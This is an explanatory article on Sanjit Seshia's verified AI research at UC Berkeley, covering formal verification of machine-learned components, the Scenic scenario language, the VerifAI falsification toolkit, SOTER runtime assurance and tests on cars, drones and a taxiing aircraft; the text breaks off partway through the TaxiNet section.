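# Sanjit Seshia's verified AI program at UC Berkeley

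## What verified AI means and why the usual methods of proof fall short

Verified AI is a research program that applies formal methods to self-driving cars, aircraft, robots and other systems with machine-learned parts. Formal methods are mathematical techniques for specifying, designing and checking systems. Engineers use them routinely on computer chips and have used them widely to find software bugs. The program aims to build systems with strong evidence, and ideally a proof, that they meet requirements written in mathematics. Sanjit Seshia, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, has led the work since 2016.

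Seshia's verified AI program began with a white paper he wrote with two Berkeley colleagues, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry. Carnegie Mellon University had invited white papers for a technical meeting the day before a public workshop on safety and control for AI, which it held with the White House in June 2016. The university's announcement, *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2016), gave the example of an autonomous car in a highway construction zone on a rainy night. The Berkeley paper set out five challenges and offered one principle for meeting each. The three revised it over the next years, and the fullest version, *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2022), appeared in the magazine *Communications of the ACM* in July 2022. It kept the five challenges and offered three principles for each, fifteen in all.

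### How formal verification works

A verifier is a program that takes three inputs. S is a model of the system. E is an environment model, a mathematical description of everything outside the system that can affect it. Φ is the specification, or property to check, which states precisely what the system must or must not do. The verifier returns yes if S satisfies Φ in E, and some tools also return a proof. If not, it usually returns a counterexample, which is a concrete run of the system that violates Φ.

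A proof covers every run that the environment model E allows, which no amount of ordinary testing can match, but it covers only those runs. If the model of the road leaves out cyclists, the proof does not apply when cyclists are present.

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry use the term "formal methods" broadly to include any technique that uses some aspect of formal specification, verification or synthesis. Simulation therefore counts if a formal specification guides it, and chip designers already work this way. But a simulation that finds no counterexample does not prove that none exists, and readers may expect a stronger guarantee from the word "verified". Much of the later disagreement about the program stems from this definition.

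The article's running example is a car with automatic emergency braking. A camera sends images to a neural network, the network reports whether there is an obstacle ahead, a controller decides whether to brake, and the vehicle responds, which changes what the camera films next. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia built the example in simulation for *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (2017). In their main version, radar measures distances up to 30 metres, and the car relies on the camera network only for obstacles farther off. The requirement is that the car never hits the obstacle. Even for this seemingly modest problem, E, Φ and S are each hard to write down, which accounts for the first three of the five challenges.

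### The environment: an open road

Engineers verifying a device driver know which signals it can receive. They let those signals take any value within stated limits, and if the property holds for every combination, they have a proof. This approach fails on a road because, if the model lets the surrounding cars do anything, one of them can always cause an accident, and the verifier produces many counterexamples that no engineer would call bugs. Seshia and his colleagues propose using probabilities where someone can estimate them reliably and leaving behaviour unconstrained elsewhere. Scenic, the group's language for describing environments, grew out of this idea.

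Human behavior is also hard to model, including that of the driver in a partly automated car. Hand-written models of drivers miss how much people vary, and models fitted to data are only as good as the data and the chosen variables. Seshia and his colleagues suggest starting with a template from experts, using learning to complete it before the car goes on the road, and updating the model as the car drives.

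That still leaves objects and agents that nobody thought to model. In *Introspective Environment Modeling*, Seshia (2019) proposed analysing the car and its sensors to work out which assumptions about the world would make the car safe, rather than describing the world first and asking whether the car is safe in it. The car then checks those assumptions as it drives.

Seshia's example is an autonomous car travelling at 20 metres per second past a line of five slow cars, A to E, any of which might pull out. He assumes a braking distance of 40 metres, so only A and B are close enough to matter, and allows two seconds to stop. Lanes are 3 metres wide and cars at most 2, so a neighbour has to drift about a metre sideways to get in the way. This gives two assumptions: A's sideways speed stays below 1 metre per second, and B's below 0.5. B's limit is stricter because it is farther ahead and has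 longer to drift across. A laser sensor can check both speeds every few milliseconds, and if either assumption fails, the car switches to a degraded mode with a weaker guarantee. The arithmetic is rough, because a car that brakes evenly from 20 metres per second over 40 metres needs four seconds to stop. A real design would need a longer time window and recalculated limits. Seshia found deriving the assumptions by hand tedious even for this toy case, and he wanted algorithms to do it.

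The requirement also has to change. "Never hit anything" is impossible to monitor, because the car does not know about every object. Seshia replaces it with a requirement about the objects the sensors can detect over the next few seconds. This is valid only if meeting the new requirement guarantees the old one for those few seconds, which depends on an accurate model of the sensors. He admits that sensors are hard to model, but argues that they are easier to model than the world, since there are far fewer types of sensor than possible environments.

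A useful assumption must also be easy to check, as weak as possible, and likely to fail well before an accident, leaving time to react. The group had an algorithm for a simplified case in which cars move on a grid and one car must keep another in view while a third can cut in between. The algorithm maps every way the other cars can force a failure, then looks for the set of moves with the lowest total penalty to rule out, at least a chosen number of steps before the failure. When set to give one step of warning, it returned three moves to forbid. Seshia acknowledges that the map is hard to scale to large problems, that the method needs a world that can sensibly be divided into squares, and that the sensor model is very simple.

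### The specification: what is a pedestrian?

The specification Φ for the whole car is a one-line requirement that its distance to the obstacle stay above zero, but nobody can write such a specification for the neural network.

A specification of the detector would have to define which of the camera's possible images contain a pedestrian. The images in the example measure 1000 by 600 pixels, with three colour channels of 256 levels each. That allows 256 to the power of 1,800,000 different images, a number with more than four million digits and too many to list. The specification would instead have to be a rule about pixel values that is true of exactly the images with a pedestrian in them. Such a rule is hard to write because people walk behind parked vans, push bicycles and carry umbrellas, and a life-size poster of a person can produce nearly the same pixels as the person. The rule would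 also be a perfect pedestrian detector, so the network would no longer be needed.

The difficulty therefore comes from the task, and a detector written by hand would have it too, as Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry point out. Machine learning usually relies on labelled photographs, which specify the right answer for only a finite set of images.

The solution is to specify the behaviour of the whole car and work out what that requires of the detector. Dreossi and colleagues did this by replacing the network with two stand-ins, one that is always right and one that is always wrong. Neither needs any images, so simulating the car from many starting speeds and distances takes fairly little computation. If the car crashes even with the always-right stand-in, the fault lies outside the detector, and if it stays safe even with the always-wrong one, the detector's mistakes do no harm. The detector's accuracy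 matters only in the remaining cases, the "region of uncertainty", where the car is safe with the first stand-in but not with the second.

They then tested AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, on generated pictures of a car on a desert road, and found that it tended to miss cars in the middle of the road. Whether a miss mattered depended on the rest of the system, which a test of the classifier alone would not show. When the braking car started at 25 miles per hour and 40 metres from the obstacle, the miss led to a collision, with a robustness value of −24.60. A robustness value measures how far a run is from violating the specification, and a negative value means a violation. At the same speed with 45 metres of room, the value was 7.67 and the car stopped in time. Another classifier, Inception-v3, missed a car less than 5 metres away, but this had no effect because radar handles that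 range.

The method narrows down where the detector has to be right, but it does not define a car. The correct label for each picture is known because the picture generator put a car there, so the findings hold for the pictures the generator can make. Dreossi and colleagues write that one cannot expect to prove systems of this kind correct, and they search for counterexamples instead.

Other researchers later automated part of the derivation. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) gives a way to compute the weakest condition on a network's outputs under which the rest of the system stays safe. The researchers judged it infeasible to prove that the network always meets this condition, because the network, the sensor and the surroundings are too complex, so they use the condition to monitor the network while the system runs.

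For specification, the 2022 article also proposes combining yes-or-no requirements with numerical scores, since a designer may accept a trade-off in comfort but not in collisions. It also proposes inferring specifications from data and demonstrations. This may be good enough for components such as detectors, where people often don't need to read the inferred specification.

### The learned component and the tools to analyse it

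The system S is normally the easy input, because the circuit or program can be read directly. A neural network can be read too, but its millions of parameters and enormous input space make it too large for most exact analysis. Some systems also keep learning after release, so a proof about last month's version may not apply to today's.

The authors want simpler stand-ins for networks, of which the always-right and always-wrong classifiers are an extreme case. They also want networks that produce explanations for their outputs, which would make the networks easier to model. Third, they propose searching a semantic feature space, the small set of meaningful variables behind an image, instead of the pixels. In the desert-road pictures, only the obstacle's sideways position, its distance and the brightness varied. A search over three variables is manageable, and a failure it finds describes a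 situation that could occur on a road, whereas a failure found by altering a few scattered pixels often does not. However, someone has to choose the variables and supply a renderer that turns them into images.

Even with good models, existing solvers fall short. A car combines continuous motion with discrete decisions, and the general verification problem for such systems is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer every case correctly. Seshia and his colleagues instead treat verification as optimisation and search for the run with the lowest robustness value, as their toolkit VerifAI does. They also call for randomly generating test and training data under formal constraints, and for contracts that would let engineers check a system part by part.

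### Designing for failure while the car is running

The last challenge is to build systems that are correct by construction, so that they need no checking afterwards. One proposal pairs a learning algorithm with a verifier or falsifier that returns counterexamples until it finds no more. The white paper had called this challenge perhaps the toughest of the five, and its authors doubted that anyone could build a self-driving car this way. They expected such systems to need checks and a means of recovery at runtime as well.

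The standard design for that is Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001. It has two controllers. The advanced controller performs well, but nobody has proved it safe. The safe controller is slower or more cautious, but comes with a proof that it keeps the system within a set of safe states. A small decision module checks the system's state at regular intervals and chooses which controller is in charge. Engineers call this kind of arrangement runtime assurance.

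*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) turned Simplex into a programming framework for robots. The programmer supplies both controllers, a checking interval, the set of safe states and a smaller "safer" set inside it, and the compiler generates the decision module. While the advanced controller is in charge, the module computes at each check every state the robot could reach within the next two intervals, whatever commands it received. If any of those states is unsafe, the safe controller takes over. The advanced controller resumes once the robot is in the safer set. The module looks two intervals ahead because it checks only once per interval, and the safe controller must get at least one turn before the robot could leave the safe states.

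Desai and colleagues proved that a robot that starts out safe under this scheme stays safe, on three conditions:

- Both controllers run at least once per interval.
- The safe controller never leads out of the safe set.
- No sequence of commands can take the robot from the safer set to an unsafe state within two intervals.

The proof assumes nothing about the advanced controller except the range of commands it can issue, so the controller can be a neural network.

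Desai and colleagues tested SOTER on a surveillance drone. One circuit took 10 seconds with the advanced controller alone, which risked collisions, 24 seconds with the safe controller alone, and 14 seconds with SOTER. In 104 hours of simulated flight, safe controllers took over 109 times to avert a possible failure, and the advanced controllers were in control more than 96 percent of the time. The drone also crashed 34 times, about once every three hours. In each crash the decision module had switched correctly, but the processor did not run the safe controller in time. The crashes do not contradict the safety theorem, because its assumption about the computer's timing had failed, but the crash rate is high for a system with a safety proof. Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system would prevent such crashes. In *SOTER on ROS*, Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues (2020)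 moved the framework to the Robot Operating System, widely used robotics software, and tested it in simulation on a task with several robots.

The drone study assumed fixed obstacles at known positions, no wind, and trustworthy estimates of the drone's own state. The braking car can't rely on the same assumptions about obstacles, because it uses the neural network to detect distant ones. SOTER can override an unsafe controller, but if the network misses a stopped car, nothing triggers the decision module to step in. For runtime assurance to help here, the car needs assumptions it can check with sensors that there is better reason to trust, which is why the authors make runtime assurance depend on their work on environment models.

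### What was finished by 2022

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry reported that two open-source tools, Scenic and VerifAI, had been applied to industrial-scale systems in driving and aerospace. They also reported that runtime assurance could wrap unverified components, including learned ones, but only for particular classes of system or with hand-designed monitors and fallbacks.

They described most of the rest as early work. Algorithms had extracted monitorable assumptions only in simple cases. Research on contracts for systems with probabilistic behaviour had produced some promising first results. Correct-by-construction methods were very new, and nobody had yet achieved provably safe end-to-end deep reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to turn sensor data directly into actions. The finished tools search and sample, while most of the methods that would yield proofs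 about learned components were still at an early stage.

Seshia has since returned to proof with a different approach. In *Certificates in AI* (2025), Barrett, Henzinger and Seshia advocate machine learning systems that provide each result with a certificate that others can check.

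## Scenic: describing an environment as a probabilistic program

Scenic is a programming language for describing the surroundings of a car, aircraft or robot. Fremont, Yue and colleagues (2019) presented it in *Scenic* as a way to write the environment models needed for verified AI and to generate images for training and testing neural networks.

Scenic is a probabilistic programming language. A probabilistic program makes random choices as it runs, so it defines a probability distribution over outputs. The programmer can state conditions, and any run that breaks one is thrown away. If a program picks x uniformly between 0 and 1 and then requires x to be above 0.5, the remaining outputs are uniform between 0.5 and 1.

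In Scenic, an engineer writes down the regularities of road traffic, such as cars facing along the road, and leaves the gaps between them, their colours and the weather to chance. Placing a dozen cars on a map at random would leave some sideways and others overlapping, while fixing every position by hand would produce only one situation. The resulting distribution over situations is called a scenario, and one situation drawn from it is a scene.

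### A four-line program

This program, a light adaptation of an example by Fremont and colleagues, generates views of an oncoming car:

```
model scenic.simulators.gta.model
ego = Car
oncoming = Car offset by (Range(-10, 10), Range(20, 40)), with viewAngle 30 deg
require oncoming can see ego
```

The first line loads a library specific to the simulator, the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The library contains the map of the roads, the direction of traffic at each point and a definition of `Car`. Scenic itself has only general geometry built in.

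The second line creates the ego, Scenic's term for the car that carries the camera. The line gives no position, so the library's defaults place the car at a uniformly random point on the road, facing the direction of traffic there.

The third line places another car 20 to 40 metres ahead of the first and up to 10 metres to either side, with every value in those ranges equally likely. This car also faces along the road wherever it is placed. Its field of view is 30 degrees wide.

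The last line is a hard constraint, which every scene must satisfy. It requires the camera car to be inside the second car's field of view, so the second car must be heading roughly towards the camera. The programmer therefore does not have to work out where the oncoming lanes are. Scenic also applies three hard constraints by default: objects must lie within the permitted area, must not overlap and must be visible from the ego.

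Phrases such as `offset by`, `left of` and `facing` express spatial relations, and the programmer can combine them in any order. To place a car half a metre from the kerb, for example, Scenic needs the car's width, which depends on the model, so it picks the model first and then computes the position.

A soft constraint has to hold only some of the time. Writing `require[0.5]` in the last line means that at least half the scenes must have an oncoming car. Scenic enforces the condition with probability 0.5 and otherwise ignores it. This achieves the minimum if Scenic chooses once per scene whether to enforce the condition and keeps that choice until it generates a valid scene. But under a literal reading of the formal definition in the 2019 paper, Scenic chooses again on every attempt, and the share of scenes with an oncoming car can then fall below half. If one attempt in five met the condition,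 only a third of the finished scenes would.

The first version of Scenic described still scenes. In *Scenic* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues added behaviours, which are functions that choose an agent's actions at each time step. Adding `with behavior FollowLaneBehavior` to the third line makes the second car drive. The simulator computes the physics and returns the new positions, and the behaviour can react to them. An interrupt can override a behaviour, for instance by braking hard whenever an object comes within 5 metres. Constraints can also require that something always hold or eventually happen during a simulation, and Scenic discards any simulation that breaks one.

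The programmer chose the range of 20 to 40 metres and the assumption that all distances in it are equally likely. Scenic's main weakness is that every result depends on a distribution that a person wrote. If a detector misses the oncoming car in 3 percent of the scenes this program generates, its failure rate on real roads could be much higher or lower. Programmers can fit some distributions to data, as Fremont and colleagues did for car colours, but they still decide what varies and what stays fixed.

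### How Scenic draws a scene

Scenic generates scenes by rejection sampling. It runs the program, making all the random choices, and checks the constraints. If any constraint fails, it discards the scene and starts again. The accepted scenes follow exactly the distribution that the program defines, because rejection does not change the relative probabilities of valid scenes.

The time needed to generate a scene depends on how often a draw meets the constraints. If one draw in five does, a scene takes five draws on average, and if one in a thousand does, it takes a thousand. If the constraints contradict each other, the procedure never ends. Fremont and colleagues found that every reasonable scenario they tried needed at most several hundred draws, which took a few seconds.

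Scenic removes impossible regions before it starts drawing, so it needs fewer draws to find a valid scene. The simplest method uses the size of the objects. The centre of a car 2 metres wide must be at least 1 metre from the edge of the road, so Scenic can ignore the strips along the edges. A second method uses direction. In the oncoming-car program the two cars are never more than about 41 metres apart, so Scenic can ignore any stretch of one-way street with no suitably angled road within that distance. A third removes roads too narrow to fit the required arrangement, such as three lanes of traffic. These methods never remove a valid scene, and they could cut the number of draws by a factor of three or more.

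The 2020 version added a check based on time limits. For example, a car that can travel at most 15 metres per second and must reach a junction within 10 seconds has to start within 150 metres of it. Scenic cannot otherwise predict how a simulation will unfold, because the simulator handles the physics, so it may have to run a simulation before rejecting it.

### Control improvisation

The theory behind this kind of constrained randomness is called control improvisation. It began with software that improvises jazz melodies, which must follow the harmony, resemble a reference tune without copying it, and vary from one performance to the next. Fremont, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Control Improvisation*, turned these demands into a general problem about generating strings of symbols. The task is to build a random generator that meets three requirements:

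- Hard constraint: every output obeys a given rule.
- Soft constraint: an output meets a second rule with probability at least 1 − ε.
- Randomness: each output that the hard constraint permits has a probability between λ and ρ.

A positive λ guarantees that every permitted output can appear, which matters in software testing. A ρ below 1 stops any single output from appearing too often, which matters in music.

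Their small example uses strings of three binary digits. The hard constraint forbids two 1s in a row, which leaves 000, 001, 010, 100 and 101. The soft constraint asks for strings that differ from 001 in at most one place, and of those five only 000, 001 and 101 qualify. If ε is 0, only these three may appear, and if ρ is also 1/4, their probabilities add up to at most 3/4, so no such generator exists. Raising ρ to 1/3 makes one possible. So does raising ε to 1/4, provided λ is 0, because the generator can then choose equally among the three strings and 100.

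In general, let I be the number of permitted outputs and A the number that also meet the soft constraint. Fremont and colleagues proved that a generator exists exactly when I lies between 1/ρ and 1/λ, A is at least (1 − ε)/ρ, and I − A is at most ε/λ. How hard it is to build one depends on how the rules are written. They gave an efficient method for rules written as deterministic finite automata, which are machines that read a string one symbol at a time. If the machines can have several possible next steps for the same symbol, the problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions to a logical formula.

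Scenic extends control improvisation by letting a program specify a full distribution, rather than only upper and lower limits on the probability of each output. Unlike a generator in the 2017 theory, Scenic's rejection sampling is not guaranteed to finish in finite time on average.

### Retraining a car detector

The main experiment in the 2019 paper used SqueezeDet, a neural network that draws boxes around cars in road images. The images came from Grand Theft Auto V, with 13 car models and 14 types of weather. Fremont and colleagues measured precision, the share of the network's boxes that match a car in the image, and recall, the share of cars that the network finds.

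They first trained the network on 4,000 Scenic images showing one to four cars each. On 200 new images from the same scenarios, precision was 83.1 percent and recall 92.6 percent. Precision was 85.7 percent and recall 94.3 percent at noon in sunshine, compared with 72.8 and 92.8 percent at midnight in rain. At midnight in rain, more of the network's boxes were false or badly placed, but it found about the same share of the cars.

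The next test concerned cars that partly hide one another. Fremont and colleagues started with 5,000 images from Driving in the Matrix, a dataset that other researchers had made by letting the game's own software drive and taking screenshots at regular intervals. They replaced 250 of these images, or 5 percent, with Scenic images of overlapping cars and trained the network again. They tested it on 200 images from each source and averaged the results over eight training runs.

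| Training images | Matrix test: precision | Matrix test: recall | Overlap test: precision | Overlap test: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix only | 72.9 ± 3.7 | 37.1 ± 2.1 | 62.8 ± 6.1 | 65.7 ± 4.0 |
| 95% Matrix, 5% Scenic | 73.1 ± 2.3 | 37.0 ± 1.6 | 68.9 ± 3.2 | 67.3 ± 2.4 |

Precision on overlapping cars rose by 6.1 points, with no loss on the original images. That gain is only as large as the variation between runs in the first row, and the gain in recall is smaller than that variation. A second experiment, which gave a clearer result, started from 1,000 Scenic images of two cars placed at random. Replacing 30 percent of them with images of overlapping cars raised recall on the overlap test from 82.1 to 90.1 percent, without lowering recall on ordinary two-car images.

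In both experiments, the overlap test images came from the same Scenic program as the added training images. The network got better at the kind of overlap this program describes, in the graphics of one game. The researchers had to remove some images by hand because their reconstructed map of the game put cars on pavements and central reservations.

Fremont and colleagues then used Scenic to diagnose a failure. The network trained on the 4,000 Scenic images had detected three cars in a picture of one, seen from behind at a slight angle. The researchers wrote that scene as a program and made variants that changed some features and kept others fixed, with 150 images for each. Precision was 80.3 percent when the car's model and colour varied but only 50.5 percent when the background varied, so the background was not the cause. After nine variants, they attributed the failure to the car's model,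 its closeness to the camera and the viewing angle. Some of these comparisons are weak evidence, since they took a difference of 6.5 points as confirmation that closeness mattered, but one of 5.5 points as a sign that the model mattered little for cars close to the camera.

Retraining gave the diagnosis some support. Replacing 10 percent of the training set with images of close cars raised precision on a general test from 82.9 to 87.4 percent, while recall fell from 92.7 to 91.6 percent. Adding cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the failed picture, a standard technique, lowered precision to 78.7 percent. These early results come from a small detector from 2017, so they are weak evidence of how much today's networks would gain.

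### Three dimensions and more simulators

Early Scenic treated the world as flat and every object as a rectangle. This worked for roads but little else. A robot vacuum cleaner under a table counted as colliding with it, and a car behind a building could count as visible. *GzScenic* (2021), which introduced a tool that generates scenes for the Gazebo robot simulator, also noted that Scenic could not arrange objects in three dimensions.

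Vin, Kashiwa and colleagues removed these limits in *3D Environment Modeling for Falsification and Beyond with Scenic 3.0* (2023). Objects can now have any three-dimensional shape, and Scenic traces rays between them to decide what is visible. Constraints over time can use linear temporal logic, a standard notation for statements about the order of events. One line can now require that two cars stay out of a junction until a third has entered it, a kind of rule that used to take about eight lines. The syntax also changed slightly, from `Car` in the example above to `new Car`.

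Vin and colleagues tested a robot vacuum cleaner in a simulated room with a dining table, chairs, a couch and scattered toys. The specification required it to clean at least a third of the room within five minutes. They ran 25 simulations with each of six toy counts, from 0 to 16. Performance fell as toys were added, and with 16 toys the robot failed in 11 of the 25 runs. In a second study, they generated images of a car that stays hidden behind buildings until it is within 75 metres. The older version of Scenic would have labelled some of the hidden cars as visible, an error that users had corrected by hand.

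Scenic also connects to the driving simulators CARLA, LGSVL and MetaDrive, the robot simulator Webots and the flight simulator X-Plane. To add another simulator, a developer writes a library of its object types and an interface that passes scenes to it. Fremont and colleagues ran the same driving program in both CARLA and LGSVL.

### ScenicRules: a benchmark with ranked rules

A car sometimes has to break one rule to keep another, for example by leaving its lane to avoid a fallen scooter rider. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) is a driving benchmark built around such conflicts, with 227 Scenic scenarios and 19 rules in ranked groups. Avoiding collisions ranks highest, followed by staying on the correct part of the road, while progress and passenger comfort come last. Users can change the order, for instance to let an ambulance drive against traffic.

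Each broken rule adds a penalty of 2 to the power of the number of rules ranked below it. In an example with four rules, the penalties are 8, 4, 1 and 1, so breaking the top rule alone adds a larger penalty than breaking the other three together.

Two hundred of the scenarios cover common manoeuvres. An algorithm selected them from thousands of combinations so that every omitted combination differs from a selected one in at most two features. The other 27 are near-accidents based on collision reports filed in California. For these, Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the Scenic programs from short summaries, and people usually made only minor corrections, so the results also depend on the distributions the model drafted.

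To check the ranking, Chang and colleagues compared it with people's choices between pairs of driving paths. It matched the majority's choice 80.9 percent of the time, close to the roughly 84 percent for a typical individual. In one case where they differed, pedestrians walked up close to the car. The default ranking placed swerving to keep a distance above holding course, but most people preferred the car to hold its course.

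The researchers then tested two driving agents in MetaDrive, a rule-based planner and a neural network trained by trial and error. The learned agent broke every rule at least once, and the planner broke all but one. Depending on the type of scenario, between 77 and 99 percent of runs broke at least one rule. These are not crash rates, since the rules include keeping to the middle of the lane, and the search steered towards failures. The average penalties, on a scale where 1 means that the agent broke every rule, are more informative:

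| Scenarios | Rule-based planner | Learned agent |
|---|---|---|
| Common, vehicles only | 0.127 | 0.134 |
| Common, with pedestrians or cyclists | 0.124 | 0.161 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | 0.470 | 0.252 |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | 0.265 | 0.105 |

The planner did slightly better in common traffic and much worse in near-accidents, so which agent looks safer depends on the mix of scenarios the benchmark's designers chose. Both agents are simple, and Chang and colleagues leave tests of more advanced systems to future work.

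## VerifAI: searching simulations for failures

VerifAI is an open-source toolkit that runs a system in simulation many times, looking for situations where it violates its specification. Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues described the first version in *VERIFAI* (2019). Searching for failures this way is called falsification. It is easier than proof because it needs to find only one bad run, while a proof has to cover every run. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) points out that falsification also requires fewer assumptions about a neural network's internals.

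The user supplies the system, an environment model, which is usually a Scenic program, and a specification. VerifAI then repeats four steps:

1. A sampler picks a point in the semantic feature space, such as particular positions for the cars, a colour for each and a time of day.
2. A simulator sets up that situation and runs the whole system in it, including the sensors, the neural network, the controller and the vehicle.
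3. A monitor checks the run against the specification and gives it a robustness value.
4. VerifAI records the point and its score, and some samplers use the score to choose the next point.

VerifAI treats the simulator as a black box. It sends settings and receives a record of what happened, so engineers can connect it to whichever simulator they already use.

In one of the first tests, a simulated car had to steer around a broken-down car behind some traffic cones. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones, and the car started to change lanes when the estimate fell below 15 metres. The search could vary the position and direction of every object, the colour of the broken-down car, and the moving car's speed and reaction time. It found that the network missed the cones when the car behind them was orange. The moving car then started to change lanes too late and hit the broken-down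 car.

### Scoring a run

Users usually write the specification in metric temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must happen and by when. For example, if the specification is "always stay more than 2 metres from other cars", the robustness value is the smallest distance in the run minus 2, because the rule must hold at every moment. Three runs with smallest distances of 5, 3.1 and 1.4 metres score 3, 1.1 and −0.6, and the last is a counterexample.

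The scores show that the second run came closer to a violation than the first, a difference that a yes-or-no check would miss. Situations similar to the second run are therefore a better place to look next.

A longer specification's score is calculated from the scores of its parts. "Always" takes the lowest score over time and "eventually" the highest. "And" takes the lower of two scores, "or" takes the higher, and "not" reverses the sign. A drawback is that "and" can compare metres with seconds or degrees, so the engineer's choice of units can affect where the search goes.

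### Choosing the next simulation

Passive samplers ignore the scores. The simplest draws points at random, which can leave gaps and clusters. The Halton sampler follows a fixed sequence that fills the space evenly. For one variable between 0 and 1, the sequence can begin 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8, so each new point falls in a gap left by earlier ones.

Guided samplers, which the toolkit calls active, use the scores. The cross-entropy sampler divides each variable's range into buckets and shifts probability towards the buckets that have produced failures. Bayesian optimisation builds a statistical estimate of the score across the whole space and uses it to choose the next point. The *Search Techniques* page of VerifAI's documentation also lists simulated annealing as a guided method.

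A guided sampler can find one kind of failure and then keep producing near-copies of it. *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* (Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues, 2021) added a sampler that balances repeating what worked against trying something new. It scores each bucket by adding the share of its past samples that were counterexamples to a bonus for having few samples, √(2 ln t / T), where t is the total number of samples so far and T is the number from that bucket. Suppose that after 100 samples one bucket has produced 20 counterexamples in 50 tries and another has produced 1 in 4. The first scores 0.40 + 0.43 = 0.83 and the second scores 0.25 + 1.52 = 1.77, so the sampler picks the second over the first, even though a smaller share of its samples were counterexamples.

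Viswanadha and colleagues compared the samplers on seven driving scenarios in the simulator CARLA, for 30 minutes each. The new sampler found more counterexamples than Halton. It found slightly fewer than cross-entropy, but a more varied set. Running five simulations at once gave roughly three to five times as many runs in the same time.

The researchers also tested a car that had to keep 5 metres from each of five others at a junction. When a run counted as a failure only if it violated all five requirements, the cross-entropy sampler found no failures. The new sampler, which can build on partial failures, found runs that violated all five when the researchers ranked the requirements and ran simulations in parallel.

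Guided search finds failures but does not give the probability of failure. If 1 percent of situations lead to a crash and the sampler learns where they are, most of its later runs may be crashes. The share of runs that crash then reflects how well the sampler works and is a poor measure of how safe the car is. Viswanadha and colleagues therefore calculated confidence intervals only for the Halton runs, which they treated as an approximation of random sampling.

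In the first VerifAI paper, a controller for balancing a pole on a cart failed in 38 of 1,000 simulations. The text describes the sampling as guided, but a caption describes it as random. The 3.8 percent is an estimate of the controller's failure rate only if the sampling was random, and then only for the range of carts and poles tested.

### Finding where a detector's mistakes matter

In their 2017 study of the braking car, Dreossi and colleagues used the always-right and always-wrong stand-ins to narrow the search for the network's mistakes. Their method, which they call compositional falsification, searches only pictures in the region of uncertainty, where the car's safety depends on the detector.

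To find likely mistakes, they generated 1,000 desert-road pictures spread evenly over the range of positions, distances and brightness. They ran the network on each picture and interpolated between the results to map, with little computation, where the network was likely to miss a car. On 300 random pictures, the map's predictions differed from AlexNet's results 8.7 percent of the time and from Inception-v3's 17.3 percent of the time. A suspected mistake therefore remains a candidate until a simulation of the whole car confirms that it causes a violation.

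They moved the obstacle and confirmed that AlexNet's mistakes had caused crashes. In one run, the car started at 27 miles per hour, 45 metres from an obstacle in the middle of the road, and the robustness value was −23.86. With the obstacle off to one side, where AlexNet was expected to recognise it, the value rose to 9.09 and the car stopped in time.

They also searched for failures in a second simulated car directly, without the stand-ins. The car had to brake for cows, and its network classified 95 percent of the validation images correctly. Most of the misclassified images that the search found led to a collision with a cow.

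### Error tables and retraining

VerifAI collects counterexamples in an error table, with a row for each counterexample and a column for each feature, such as car model, background and brightness. Engineers can look for patterns in the table or use it to guide the next search.

Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, tried this on SqueezeDet, the car detector from the Scenic experiments. In a table of 500 counterexamples, 13 showed a white car from behind on a forest road, with other cars facing the camera. They concluded that the network does not detect white cars driving away on forest roads. Thirteen cases are weak evidence for that, and the picture generator may simply have produced many such scenes. The table was more useful for guiding the search. When they limited the search to features drawn from the table, they found 329 misclassified pictures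 in 10,000 attempts, compared with 103 for random sampling and 287 for Halton sampling.

Counterexamples can also serve as training data, since their correct labels are known. The researchers trained the detector on 1,500 generated pictures, and it reached 98 percent precision and recall on new ones. They then added 750 counterexamples to the training set and trained again. For comparison, they trained another version with cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the original pictures. They tested all versions on a separate mix of counterexamples:

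| Added to the training set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.1% | 76.3% |
| Altered copies of existing pictures | 69.9% | 81.4% |
| Counterexamples from random sampling | 77.0% | 88.2% |
| Counterexamples from Halton sampling | 79.8% | 88.3% |
| Counterexamples from cross-entropy sampling | 78.4% | 78.7% |

The test favours the retrained networks because it consists of pictures that the original network got wrong, and almost any different network would get some of them right. The experiment also didn't include a network trained with 750 ordinary new pictures, so some of the gain may come from adding new data of any kind.

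In a further experiment, Dreossi and colleagues repeated the cycle of searching and retraining. Collecting the counterexamples took about 6 hours in the first round, 14 in the second and 26 in the third, and they stopped the fourth round after more than 50 hours. They regard the growing search time as an informal measure of increasing assurance. This measure applies only to the pictures their generator could make from 35 backgrounds and 36 car models.

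### A taxiing aircraft

TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A camera on the right wing films the view ahead, a neural network estimates the plane's distance and angle from the centreline, and a conventional controller uses those estimates to steer. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) used VerifAI to test TaxiNet in the flight simulator X-Plane. Boeing did not at first tell the Berkeley researchers which images it had used for training, so they did not know where to expect gaps in the training data.

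Boeing required the plane to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. In most tests it started up to 8 metres away and up to 30 degrees off course, so the researchers gave it the first 10 seconds of each 30-second run to come within 1.5 metres and required it to stay there for the rest. The robustness value is 1.5 minus the largest distance in metres from the centreline after the tenth second. The Scenic program also varied the starting point along 2,000 metres of runway, the time of day between 6 am and 6 pm, the clouds and the rain.

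TaxiNet met the relaxed requirement in 55.2 percent of about 4,000 randomly sampled runs and left the runway altogether in 9.1 percent. Because the sampling was random, these percentages estimate failure rates for the mix of conditions in the program, but not for any real airport.

Plots of the recorded scores pointed to three main causes:

- **Early morning:** The plane consistently failed to follow the centreline in dim light.
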